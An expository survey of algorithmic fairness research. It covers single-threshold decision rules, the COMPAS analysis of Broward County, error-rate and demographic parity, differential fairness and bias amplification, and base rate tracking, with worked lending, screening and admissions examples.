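Suppose that acting on a person costs c, and brings a benefit b if the person has the predicted outcome. Acting could mean giving somebody a blood test, or detaining a defendant before trial. For a person with risk r, the expected gain is

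b · r − c

which is positive when r > c/b. The best policy is to act on everyone whose risk is above c/b and on nobody else. Group membership does not appear in c/b, so the threshold is the same for every group.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* uses diabetes screening as an example. If early treatment is worth 50 times the expense and inconvenience of the test, doctors should test anyone whose risk of diabetes is above 2%. Similarly, a court that would accept four detentions to prevent one violent crime should detain anyone whose risk of committing one is above 25%. Tootell's formula for mortgage lenders was the same kind of calculation.

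A single threshold is also best if the number of detentions is fixed. If a court detains a defendant with a 20% risk and releases one with a 30% risk, it could prevent more crime on average by swapping them, whichever groups they belong to. No such swap is possible when everyone above one threshold is in jail and everyone below it is free.

The derivation assumes that c and b are the same for everybody. It also takes r as given, and r may depend on a person's group if group membership helps predict the outcome.

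### The cost of parity in Broward County

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica used records from Broward County, Florida, to examine COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk from 1 to 10. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Several groups of computer scientists had proposed algorithms to reduce such disparities, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied what would be lost by using them.

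"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" proved that equalizing detention rates with the least loss of utility means detaining the riskiest members of each group, up to the same percentage of each. Unless the groups' risk distributions match, this requires a different threshold for each group. Equalizing false positive rates with the least loss of utility also requires separate thresholds. Under either policy, a court could release a black defendant while detaining a white defendant who poses the same risk.

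They then estimated the costs from the records of 3,377 black and white defendants. The outcome they measured was an arrest for a violent crime within two years. They trained their own risk model, which did not use race, and assumed that the court would detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk.

| Requirement | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime |
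|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that a court using a single threshold would have released the defendant. Because the number of detainees is fixed, detaining a low-risk defendant means releasing a higher-risk one. The last column compares violent crime by released defendants with the amount under a single threshold.

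The single threshold left large disparities. The court would have detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would have detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote that it was ultimately unclear which course was best.

They compared parity with the policy that prevents the most crime for a given number of detentions, so parity was certain to prevent less. The data could only show how much less, and the answer applies to one county at one detention rate. They also suggested that a court could reduce the harm of errors while keeping a single threshold, by gathering better information, raising the threshold for everyone, or supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them.

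### Error rates as evidence of unfairness

The first version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues against using error rates to judge fairness. Like a hit rate, a false positive rate depends on both the threshold and the group's risk distribution, so a higher rate could result from a lower threshold or just a higher base rate.

In the Broward data, police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offenses. Accurate risk scores for a group average to the group's base rate, so the two groups' risk distributions must differ whatever information goes into the scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel grant that past discrimination helped produce such differences, but do not think this makes the scores inaccurate.

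Supporters of error-rate parity reply that a high false positive rate may be a sign that the algorithm has poor information about a group, and that requiring parity would then encourage designers to collect better data. Corbett-Davies and Goel tested this idea on the Broward scores. They measured information quality by the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect scores. This probability was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so worse information could not explain the higher false positive rate for black defendants.

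They then deliberately made the scores for black defendants less accurate by merging low-risk and high-risk defendants and giving them all the merged group's average score. This moved scores toward the middle and left fewer people above the threshold. By the time the false positive rates were equal, the measure of quality had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guesswork. The court would no longer have detained the most dangerous black defendants, but a group selected largely by chance. A designer who only has to equalize false positive rates can therefore do so by discarding information, although better information also helps in the end, since a perfect predictor makes no errors.

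A group's false positive rate can fall even when the group is worse off. Suppose prosecutors start charging many more black people with minor drug offenses, and courts release them all before trial because they pose little risk of violence. Courts needlessly detain as many black defendants as before, but the number who would not have reoffended grows, so the false positive rate for black defendants falls even though the new policy harms them.

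The expanded 2023 version turns to diabetes, where there is less disagreement about what doctors should aim for. In its data on about 15,000 American adults, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have diabetes. If doctors tested everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they would test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, they would test 79% and 67%. To test 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a test they needed, and some white Americans would have one that was not worthwhile for them.

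It is hard to see whom this kind of parity would help. But the case for a single threshold is especially strong in screening, because the person who bears the burden of the test is also the one who may benefit, and there are enough tests for everyone. In bail decisions, the defendant bears much of the burden of detention and other people get the benefit.

Corbett-Davies and Goel answer that most victims of violent crime know the offender, so the harms and benefits of detention largely fall within one community. They suppose that the best threshold in Broward County is 25%. Equalizing false positive rates would then require thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (The 2018 text reverses these figures, which contradicts its later description of the threshold for white defendants as too strict.) Some white defendants would be jailed unnecessarily, and black communities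 would suffer more crime. This answers the objection for communities but not for individuals, because his neighbors' greater safety does not compensate a man who is jailed for a crime he would never have committed.

### How far apart the error rates must be

The 2023 version also proves that, for "almost every" combination of risk distributions, no optimal policy satisfies demographic parity or equalizes false positive rates. "Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning that the exceptions are coincidences that a tiny change in the distributions would remove. But the theorem rules out only exact equality, so it would still hold if the rates differed by a hundredth of a percentage point.

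Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, shows which way the rates must differ and gives a minimum size for some of the gaps. The proof requires that a given score correspond to the same outcome rate in both groups, that higher scores correspond to higher outcome rates, and that the groups' scores satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property, the condition behind Gaebler and Goel's robust test.

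Let P be the group with the higher base rate and Q the other group. At any threshold that does not put everybody on the same side, P has a higher rate of positive decisions, a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. If O stands for a group's base rate, FNR for its false negative rate and FPR for its false positive rate, at least one of these inequalities also holds:

FNR_Q / FNR_P ≥ O_P / O_Q

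FPR_P / FPR_Q ≥ (1 − O_Q) / (1 − O_P)

Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another would repay a loan. Both right-hand sides then equal 1.5. Either the bank refuses good applicants from the second group at least 1.5 times as often as good applicants from the first, or it approves bad applicants from the first group at least 1.5 times as often as bad applicants from the second. Camp notes that fairness-checking software, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, routinely reports such ratios, and that some tools include guidance to keep them between 80% and 125%. With these base rates, a single threshold cannot keep both error ratios within that range for any scores that meet Camp's assumptions.

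The bound is less informative when the outcome is rare. In Broward, the rate of violent rearrest was 21% for black defendants and 12% for white defendants. With these rates, either the false negative rate for white defendants is at least 1.75 times the rate for black defendants, or the false positive rate for black defendants is at least 1.11 times the rate for white defendants. The actual gap in false positive rates was much larger than 11%, so the bound alone does not explain its size.

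An auditor can check Camp's assumptions because they concern a model's scores, not the true risks, which nobody can see. Camp checked them for COMPAS and found that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate, and that the ratio of black to white defendants rose with the score. Both inequalities held at ProPublica's cutoff of 5. Camp also warns against treating the results as a reason not to examine algorithms for harm.

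### Measuring departures from a single threshold

If the single threshold is the standard, it would be useful to know how far an algorithm departs from it. In *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, Arpita Biswas and colleagues propose a measure. Let p(x) be the true probability that person x has the outcome, and let f(x) be 1 if p(x) is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. If C(x) is the algorithm's decision, also 1 or 0, the degree of infra-marginality is

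η = average of |C(x) − f(x)|

This is the share of people for whom the algorithm's decision differs from the one the single threshold would give. It is zero if the algorithm applies the threshold perfectly.

Biswas and colleagues show that η differs from the algorithm's error rate by at most δ, the average of |p(x) − f(x)|. The reasoning is short. The chance that a decision C turns out to be wrong for a person with probability p is |C − p|. The distance from C to f cannot be greater than the distance from C to p plus the distance from p to f. Averaging over everyone gives

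η ≤ error rate + δ

Since δ depends on the population and the threshold but not on the algorithm, making the algorithm more accurate lowers the upper bound on η. Biswas and colleagues conclude that accuracy is aligned with this kind of fairness but not with group parity.

The conclusion is safest when the threshold is 50%, because the most accurate possible algorithm is then the one that applies the single threshold. With other thresholds, an accurate algorithm can still make many wrong decisions. An algorithm that recommended no diabetes tests would be right about roughly nine people in ten, because most people do not have diabetes. But if the proper threshold is 1.5%, it would make the wrong decision for 69% of white Americans and 81% of Asian Americans. This is consistent with the bound, which can allow almost any value of η when δ is very large, as it is here.

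η is also difficult to measure, because it requires each person's true probability. Biswas and colleagues used two public datasets, one about incomes and one about medical expenses, and replaced the true probabilities with the predictions of a model that had all the available features. They then compared classifiers that had only some of the features. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower η, and putting more weight on demographic parity raised η. The second result is unsurprising, since parity usually requires departing from a single threshold and η counts the departures.

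Defenders of a single threshold also worry that an algorithm that equalizes rates by race can make things worse for some people who are disadvantaged in another way, such as women of the advantaged race.

### Redlining and missing information

A single threshold is only as fair as the scores it applies to. American lenders once practiced redlining, denying loans to people in certain neighborhoods, often to exclude minorities. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a modern version in which a bank estimates each applicant's risk of default from their ZIP code alone. Suppose black and white applicants within a ZIP code default at similar rates, but black applicants tend to live where defaults are common. The bank can then apply one threshold to everybody and still refuse nearly all black applicants, including many whose incomes and credit histories would have qualified them.

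Checking whether the risk scores are calibrated, which is the usual test, would not reveal this. Scores are calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group, and the ZIP code scores are calibrated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an example from bail in which the decision maker ignores information about the favored group instead. Among both black and white defendants, 20% would reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk score of at least 30%. The algorithm uses prior arrests to give black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated, and the court detains the black defendants who score 40% and no white defendants.

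The same thing can happen by accident. If clinics recorded the age and weight of Asian patients badly, a model trained on those records would push their diabetes scores toward the average. In the screening example, 97% of Asian patients would then be above the 1.5% threshold instead of 81%, and the scores would still be calibrated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had deliberately left information out of a risk tool. But their simple model predicted violent crime in Broward County slightly better than COMPAS, so COMPAS was not making full use of the available information.

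They recommend examining how an algorithm works, as well as its decisions, and using all the relevant information, which sometimes includes the protected trait itself. Asian Americans have diabetes more often than white Americans of the same age and weight, so a model that ignores race underestimates their risk. A 1.5% threshold on its scores corresponds to an actual risk of about 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients. Similarly, COMPAS ignores sex. Among defendants with a score of 7, about 55% of women and 65% of men reoffended. Women with that score reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5.

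The single-threshold standard can therefore conflict with the idea that an algorithm should ignore race and sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* accepts that ignoring them may sometimes be worth the drawbacks, for example to preserve public trust. The standard is also incomplete, because the formula c/b doesn't determine what information a decision-maker should consider. A bank that uses only ZIP codes does apply one threshold to the risk it estimates from them, so an objection to the bank has to rest on a separate argument about what information it should have used.

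### An audit at LinkedIn

An audit at LinkedIn, the professional networking site, concentrated on the scores. In *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, YinYin Yu and Guillaume Saint-Jacques, who both worked there at the time, tested two of its algorithms for gender bias. InstaJob notifies members about new jobs, and People You May Know ranks possible contacts.

InstaJob predicts the outcome of notifying a member. The outcome counts as 0 if the member does not apply, 1 if the member applies and a recruiter takes an interest, and a number in between if the member applies but no recruiter takes an interest. InstaJob notifies every member whose predicted value is above a common threshold. Bias in the algorithm would therefore have to come from the predictions, for instance if it underestimated women compared with equally qualified men.

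Yu and Saint-Jacques wanted to measure only the bias the algorithm adds. Men and women may have made different choices about education and careers before they joined LinkedIn, and recruiters may have prejudices of their own. Comparing how many men and women get notifications would mix these influences with the algorithm's bias, so Yu and Saint-Jacques chose an outcome test. An auditor who has the scores can avoid infra-marginality by comparing men and women with the same score. If the women do better, the algorithm has underestimated them.

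Yu and Saint-Jacques's test counts recruiters' interest as part of the outcome, so if recruiters pass over women, an algorithm that predicts this accurately will give women lower scores and still pass. They intended to separate human bias from algorithmic bias in this way, but the distinction doesn't help a woman who never hears about a job. The test checks calibration by comparing outcomes at the same score, so it could also miss an algorithm that ignored useful information, as the redlining bank did.

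### When one threshold is no longer best

Even with perfect scores, the derivation fails if a decision's harms or benefits differ between people. Detaining a parent who is her children's only caregiver does more harm than detaining somebody without children, so c is higher and the threshold should be too. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, a co-author of the Broward study, has raised the possibility that detention does more social harm when the defendant is black, which could justify separate thresholds by race. The calculation also includes only immediate effects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that lending more readily to minorities might eventually make up for past underinvestment in their communities.

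College admissions are a clearer case, because colleges often care about the makeup of the whole class. Suppose a college values each student by the probability r that they will graduate, and adds a bonus λ for students from an underrepresented group. If it admits everyone whose total value is above t, the threshold on r is

- t for other applicants
- t − λ for applicants from the underrepresented group

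A single threshold on r is best only if λ is zero. Admissions committee members may disagree about the size of λ, but any positive value leads to two thresholds. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* proves more generally that if the committee agrees it wants both a better prepared and a more diverse class, every policy that cannot be improved on both counts at once has a threshold for each group, and these thresholds may differ.

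Some of the best-known critics of parity criteria also accept different thresholds for different groups, but they object to using a parity criterion to choose the thresholds. In a simulation of college admissions with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them, they imposed five formal definitions of fairness, one at a time. In each case, the college could have admitted a class that was both more diverse and better prepared by ignoring the definition.

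These five definitions are more complicated than demographic parity and concern what would have happened under different decisions or if an applicant's race had been different. The general theorem behind the simulation does not cover demographic parity or equal false positive rates. With two groups, a college has two thresholds to set, but the number of places fixes one once the other is chosen. The college can choose that other threshold to meet a single parity requirement, so it could satisfy demographic parity without missing a chance to improve the class on both counts. Usually, no pair of thresholds can meet a definition that imposes several requirements.

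Parity can still hurt the group it is meant to help. The 2023 version describes a hospital program for patients with complex needs, with room for 2% of about 48,600 patients. The data are a synthetic copy of real records. If the hospital enrolled the patients most likely to have high medical costs, 758 of those enrolled would turn out to have high costs, and 205 would be black. If it equalized false negative rates, the figures would fall to 747 and 113. Black patients in these data were more likely to have high costs, so parity meant raising the bar for them. (Cost is a poor measure of medical need, but that is a separate problem with the outcome.)

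Among women aged 25 to 34, by contrast, black patients had lower costs, and demographic parity, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates each enrolled more black patients than a single threshold did. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues that a hospital willing to give up some accuracy to enroll more black patients has many ways to do so, and no evident reason to prefer the ones that happen to equalize a rate.

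## Does one threshold keep disparities within those in society?

The argument for a single threshold is based on the costs and benefits of each decision, and it doesn't limit how far apart the groups' approval rates can be. Foulds and colleagues set such a limit when they call a system biased only if its disparities are worse than society's. Their other statement of the infra-marginality principle, that an auditor should take group differences in risk into account, sets no limit. A bank that applies one threshold to accurate scores takes these differences into account, but its disparities can still be much worse than society's.

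Foulds and Pan later interpreted the work of Simoiu and colleagues as a call for the single-threshold standard, which does not refer to the size of disparities in society.

### Differential fairness

To compare a system's disparities with society's, one needs a measure that applies to both. Foulds and colleagues propose differential fairness, which extends a guideline that American regulators use for hiring. Under this "80% rule", regulators generally see evidence of adverse impact if an employer selects members of one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Differential fairness replaces the fixed limit with a scale, and covers every outcome, including unfavorable ones. A system is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome y and every pair of groups i and j,

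e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | i) / P(y | j) ≤ e^ε

The smallest ε that satisfies this is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups' probabilities of the same outcome. It is 0 under parity and 0.693 if some outcome is twice as likely in one group as in another. A ratio of 80% gives an ε of 0.223.

The unfavorable outcome often determines ε. In an example from Foulds and colleagues, an employer hires everyone who scores at least 10.5 on a test. Scores follow a bell curve in each group, with averages of 10 and 12 and a standard deviation of 1. The employer hires 31% of the first group and 93% of the second, a ratio of about 3. But it rejects 69% of the first group and 7% of the second, a ratio of more than 10. ε is the natural log of the larger ratio, or 2.34.

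Foulds and colleagues want to protect people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, such as Black women, so they compute ε across combinations of traits. They prove that this ε is at least as large as the ε for any of the traits alone. In a made-up example of university admissions, ε is 0.23 for gender, 0.87 for race, and 1.51 for the two together.

Their amplification measure is the difference ε₂ − ε₁, where ε₂ describes the algorithm's decisions and ε₁ describes the outcomes in the data, treated as if society had decided them. A value of 0.1 means that the largest ratio in the decisions is about 1.1 times the largest ratio in the data. The term "bias amplification" comes from work on image models. According to *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), it offered that work a notion of bias that did not assume parity.

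### Three ways to lend to the same applicants

Suppose a bank receives 100 applicants from each of two groups and has an accurate risk score for everyone. In group A, 50 applicants have an 80% chance of repaying and 50 have a 40% chance. In group B, 25 have an 80% chance and 75 have a 40% chance. The base rate of repayment is therefore 60% in A and 50% in B. Applicants in A are 1.2 times as likely to repay as those in B, and applicants in B are 1.25 times as likely to default as those in A. The data's ε is the natural logarithm of the larger ratio, 1.25, which is about 0.223.

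With a threshold of 50%, the bank lends to 50 people in A and 25 in B. The ratio of approval rates is 2, so ε rises to 0.693 and the amplification is 0.470. The table compares this with two rules that lend more to group B.

| Lending rule | Loans in A | Loans in B | Repayment in A | Repayment in B | ε | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold of 50% | 50 | 25 | 80% | 80% | 0.693 | 0.470 |
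| No amplification | 50 | 40 | 80% | 65% | 0.223 | 0 |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 80% | 60% | 0 | −0.223 |

The bank brings the amplification to zero by making 15 more loans in B, all to people with a 40% chance of repaying, while refusing all 50 people in A with the same chance. Parity requires 25 such loans. Either rule sets a lower threshold for B than for A, which an outcome test would correctly detect.

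A threshold of 50% makes sense if the bank loses as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan. If that amount is one unit, a loan to an 80% applicant earns 0.6 units on average and a loan to a 40% applicant loses 0.2. The bank expects to earn 45 units under the single threshold, 42 if it lends to enough more applicants from B to end the amplification, and 40 under parity. It could also end the amplification by keeping B's loans at 25 and cutting A's to about 31, so that it lends only to good risks. But this would cost the bank about 11 units, because it would turn away profitable applicants.

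*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) derives the most accurate classifier when a rule caps the gap between groups' approval rates. If the ordinary single threshold already keeps the gap within the cap, it remains the most accurate choice. Otherwise, the most accurate classifier uses a separate threshold for each group. Capping the gap at the difference in base rates is one version of the no-amplification standard, so a bank whose single threshold produces a larger gap has to give up the single threshold, give up the cap, or accept a less accurate system that satisfies both.

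A single threshold does not always amplify disparities. If defaults cost the bank little enough to justify a threshold of 40%, it would lend to all 200 applicants and the disparity in lending would disappear. The applicants and their scores are the same in both cases, so a bank can amplify or remove a disparity by moving the threshold.

### Why a threshold can widen a gap

An applicant with a 40% chance of repaying adds 0.4 to the group's expected number of repayers but nothing to its number of loans, because the bank refuses everyone with that score. In the example, 20 of A's 60 future repayers have a score of 40%, compared with 30 of B's 50, so the bank refuses a third of the future repayers in A and 60% of those in B.

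The bank could avoid amplifying the disparity by using a lottery in which each applicant's chance of a loan equaled their risk score. It would lend to 60 people in A and 50 in B, with the same rule for everyone. But it would turn away some strong applicants in favor of weaker ones, and the repayment rate would fall to 67% in A and 56% in B.

Better prediction would also close the gap. A perfect predictor gives every applicant a score of 0% or 100%, so approval rates equal base rates and the bank can satisfy both standards. If the bank instead knew only each applicant's group, and the base rates were 60% and 40%, a threshold of 50% would approve everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

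*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) includes a theorem that covers the cases in between. It applies when each person is given the most likely label, which with two labels means using a 50% threshold. If the scores are calibrated, the share of people given a label can exceed the share who truly have it by at most the scores' mean absolute error, which is the average probability they assign to wrong labels. When the theorem is applied to each group of borrowers separately, the approval rate can differ from the base rate by up to 40 percentage points in A and 44 in B. The actual differences are 10 and 25 points, well below these limits, but the paper shows that some populations reach the limit.

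Dong and colleagues studied a commercial file of American voters in which a vendor had labeled each voter with their most probable race. In North Carolina, the vendor labeled 28.2% fewer voters as African-American than had identified themselves that way when registering. Poorly calibrated scores accounted for 16.3 points of the shortfall, and choosing the most likely label for each voter accounted for the other 11.9. They removed the second part by choosing all the labels together so that their totals matched the scores, which lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 84.1%. Ending amplification can therefore have little effect on accuracy when many cases are close, because changing the label of a voter who is 49% likely to be Black makes an error only slightly more likely.

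A very high threshold can turn a modest difference between groups into an enormous ratio. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) illustrates this with census records and a screening system that raises an alert when someone matches enough attributes. Asian and Pacific Islander men had 3.68 matches on average and Black women had 1.49. The men were 4.1 times as likely as the women to cause a false alert when the threshold was three matches, and 107 times as likely when it was seven.

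Yet the same change narrowed the gap in percentage points. With three matches, the false alert rates were about 70% and 17%, a gap of 53 points. With seven, they were 7.7% and 0.1%, a gap of less than 8 points. Raising the threshold therefore made the disparity worse if one divides the rates and better if one subtracts them, and the phrase "worse than those in society" doesn't specify which to do. Differential fairness uses ratios, which makes it very sensitive to rare outcomes.

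Parity and the no-amplification standard also differ in whether they limit accuracy. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) proves that if base rates differ, no classifier above a certain accuracy can select both groups at equal rates. With base rates of 60% and 50% and groups of equal size, parity requires wrong decisions for at least 5% of all applicants, equivalent to 10% of one group. The no-amplification standard sets no such limit, since a perfect classifier satisfies it.

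*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) uses "bias amplification" to mean that a single model trained on two groups has a larger gap in prediction errors between them than separate models trained on each group would. This can happen even when the groups are the same size. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows how standard training can produce a model that mostly learns the majority's traits and needs more training to learn features specific to the minority. Neither result is about approval rates, but by the theorem of Dong and colleagues, a group's approval rate can differ more from its base rate when its scores are less accurate.

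### Experiments on income and reoffending

Foulds and colleagues measured amplification in small neural networks trained on two public datasets. The Adult dataset comes from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its groups are combinations of race, gender, and nationality (American or foreign). The other dataset is COMPAS, with groups defined by race and gender.

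The network's training objective included a penalty proportional to the amount by which its ε exceeded a target. A target of zero pushes the network toward parity. Setting the target to the data's own ε penalizes the network only for amplifying the disparity already in the data.

| Dataset and target | Accuracy | ε (soft counts) | Amplification (soft counts) | Amplification (hard counts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
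| Adult, no penalty | 83.9% | 1.646 | 0.266 | 0.210 |
| Adult, data's ε | 83.9% | 1.629 | 0.249 | 0.129 |
| Adult, zero | 81.1% | 0.428 | −0.952 | −0.303 |
| COMPAS, no penalty | 70.0% | 0.773 | 0.233 | 0.351 |
| COMPAS, data's ε | 69.2% | 0.410 | −0.130 | 0.338 |
| COMPAS, zero | 68.6% | 0.180 | −0.360 | −0.339 |

Hard counts are the numbers of people who receive each prediction. Soft counts add up the predicted probabilities, so two people who each have a 40% chance of a high income together count as 0.8 of a high earner. Foulds and colleagues trained on soft counts because these change smoothly as the network learns.

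Measured by soft counts, the ordinary networks increased the largest ratio between groups to about 1.3 times its value in the data. The target of zero reduced the largest ratio from 5.2 to 1.5 on Adult and from 2.2 to 1.2 on COMPAS, but it lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on Adult and 1.4 on COMPAS.

Penalizing only amplification was less successful. On Adult it did not reduce accuracy, but the network still amplified the disparity by 0.249, hardly less than before. On COMPAS it removed the amplification from the soft counts, but the figure for the hard counts fell only from the ordinary network's 0.351 to 0.338. The hard counts reflect the decisions a defendant would experience.

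Soft counts treat each score as the probability of approval. In the lending example, they would put the bank's approval rates at 60% and 50%, and its amplification at zero, even though its threshold doubles the ratio between the groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that soft and hard counts can disagree almost completely. If everyone in one group scores 49%, everyone in another scores 51%, and the threshold is 50%, the soft gap is 2 points and the hard gap is 100. To fix this, the paper passes each score through a steep S-shaped curve centered on the threshold, which approximates counting decisions but is smooth enough for training.

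If a network's scores are calibrated within each group, the average score in each group equals that group's base rate, so the soft counts show no amplification wherever the threshold is. The soft-count figures of 0.266 and 0.233 therefore probably reflect poor calibration or the small size of some groups. Only the hard-count figures, 0.210 and 0.351, are relevant to whether thresholds amplify disparities.

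For Adult, even the baseline is uncertain. Subtracting the amplification from the network's ε gives the baseline, the data's ε, as 1.38 with soft counts and 1.91 with hard counts, a difference about twice as large as the amplification. For COMPAS, the baseline is about 0.54 with either type of count, so those results are more reliable.

Small groups add to the uncertainty. In Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, the smallest combination of race, gender and nationality in the Adult data has five people, and the median combination has 172. Because ε is the largest ratio among the groups, those five people can determine it. If none of them has the outcome, the raw estimate is infinite. The paper recommends Bayesian models that use information from related groups and quantify the uncertainty in ε. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* instead compares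 each group with everyone else and counts only the part of a disparity that sampling error cannot explain.

### Upper and lower bounds on unfairness

Foulds and colleagues suggest, informally, that their two measures are "upper and lower bounds" on a system's unfairness when nobody knows how much of society's disparity is due to oppression. If all of it is, the whole disparity in the system's decisions is unfair, and ε measures it. If none of it is, only the disparity the system adds is unfair, and the amplification measures it.

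The upper bound fails if a system reduces a legitimate difference. Suppose group A repays more often than group B, and this difference is fair. A bank that imposes parity has an ε of zero, so the bound implies that the bank cannot be unfair, yet it treats A worse than the difference warrants. A more extreme bank might approve 40% of a group in which 60% would repay, and 60% of a group in which 40% would repay. Its ε equals the data's because the formula ignores which group comes out ahead, so its amplification is zero.

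The lower bound has a better mathematical basis. Across all pairs of groups and all outcomes, the largest ratio in the system's decisions has logarithm ε₂. For the same groups and outcome, the logarithm of the ratio in the data is at most ε₁, so at least one disparity has grown by at least ε₂ − ε₁.

A particular disparity may have grown by much more than the amplification, because the largest disparity in the data and the largest in the decisions need not involve the same groups or outcomes. In the lending example, the largest disparity in the data is in default, while the largest in the bank's decisions is in approval. The amplification, which compares these two, is 0.470 on the logarithmic scale. If approval is compared with repayment instead, the ratio rises from 1.2 to 2, an increase of 0.511.

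With more groups, the measure can miss a change. Suppose there are four equally large groups, and 20% of older women would repay a loan, compared with 60% of each of the other three: younger women, older men and younger men. A bank approves 20% of all women and 60% of all men. The largest ratio between groups is 3 in both the data and the decisions, so the amplification is zero. But the bank approves younger women at a third of the rate at which they would repay, and the ratio between men and women has doubled, from 1.5 in the data to 3 in the decisions. The proof that protecting combinations of traits also protects each trait separately applies to ε, but not to the difference between two ε's.

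Foulds and colleagues also propose a version of ε for cases where a legitimate variable explains part of a disparity, such as the university department to which students apply. An auditor calculates ε within each department and reports the largest. They state a theorem that the university's overall ε cannot exceed the largest departmental ε, but there is a counterexample. Suppose one department admits 80% of applicants from each group and another admits 20%, so that ε is zero within both. If 90% of group A applies to the first department and 90% of group B to the second, the university admits 74% of A and 26% of B. Equal admission rates within departments therefore do not guarantee a small overall disparity.

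### Base rate tracking

In 2022, the philosopher Benjamin Eva, of Duke University, introduced base rate tracking, a criterion that limits disparities in both directions. It requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva 2024) splits this into two conditions, that the difference in scores should be no greater than the difference in base rates and that it should be no smaller. The first condition is the no-amplification standard applied to scores, and the second prohibits an algorithm from shrinking a real difference. Eva's example of violating the second is an algorithm that predicts similar reoffending for men and women when women reoffend much less. He considers the two conditions equally well motivated in most cases.

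Base rate tracking rests on the idea that any difference in how people are treated should be proportionate to a difference between them. In 2012, computer scientists led by Cynthia Dwork proposed a version for individuals, which requires an algorithm to give similar people similar predictions. Eva objects that somebody has to decide how similar two people are. If a second algorithm measures similarity, it also has to be tested for fairness, and equally accurate algorithms may give different answers. Base rate tracking avoids this problem because it compares groups by how common the outcome is in each.

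Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that calibrated scores always satisfy base rate tracking, since each group's average score then equals its base rate. But scores can satisfy base rate tracking without being calibrated. Suppose the base rates are 2/3 and 1/3, and an algorithm gives everyone in the first group a score of 5/6 and everyone in the second 1/2. It overestimates both base rates by 1/6, so the difference between the groups' average scores still equals the difference between their base rates.

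This makes base rate tracking a weak limit on decisions. The bank in the lending example satisfies it perfectly, with average scores of 60% and 50%, while approving one group at twice the rate of the other. Eva says most of his discussion would translate easily from scores to yes-or-no predictions, but the bank would then violate the "no greater" half of the criterion, because its approval rates differ by 25 points and the base rates by only 10.

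COMPAS presents the opposite problem. In *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Crespo, Rando and colleagues measured its departure from base rate tracking in four ways and found significant deviations each time. They conclude that supporters of the criterion have good reason to worry about racial bias in the tool. But they also note that COMPAS satisfies weak calibration, which means black and white defendants with the same score reoffend at roughly the same rate. One could therefore replace each score with the reoffending rate of the defendants who receive it. The new scores would be approximately calibrated, and so approximately satisfy base rate tracking, without changing the order of defendants or any decision about whom to detain.

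It is also unclear whether to compare groups' average scores and base rates by their differences or their ratios. Eva allows for both versions and does not choose between them. Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, considers what each version would require if it held for every possible division of the population into groups. The difference version would require perfect predictions. The ratio version would only require a score of zero for everyone without the trait and a shared score for everyone with it, which could also be zero. Stewart counts this against the ratio version but does not consider it decisive. He also notes that the philosopher Brian Hedden's argument against most statistical criteria does not apply to either version, because it does not rule out calibration, and calibration implies both versions.

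The main objection to base rate tracking is that it conflicts with error-rate parity. Let μ be a group's base rate, f⁺ the average score of people without the trait, and f⁻ the average amount by which the scores of people with the trait fall short of 1. Then:

average score = f⁺ + μ · (1 − f⁺ − f⁻)

If f⁺ and f⁻ are the same in both groups, the difference in average scores is the difference in base rates multiplied by (1 − f⁺ − f⁻). The two differences can be equal only if the predictions are perfect or the base rates are the same. Stewart and colleagues conclude that base rate tracking and equal error rates cannot both be necessary for fairness, and they prove the same result for the ratio version. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes another criterion, weaker than calibration, that is compatible with equal error rates.

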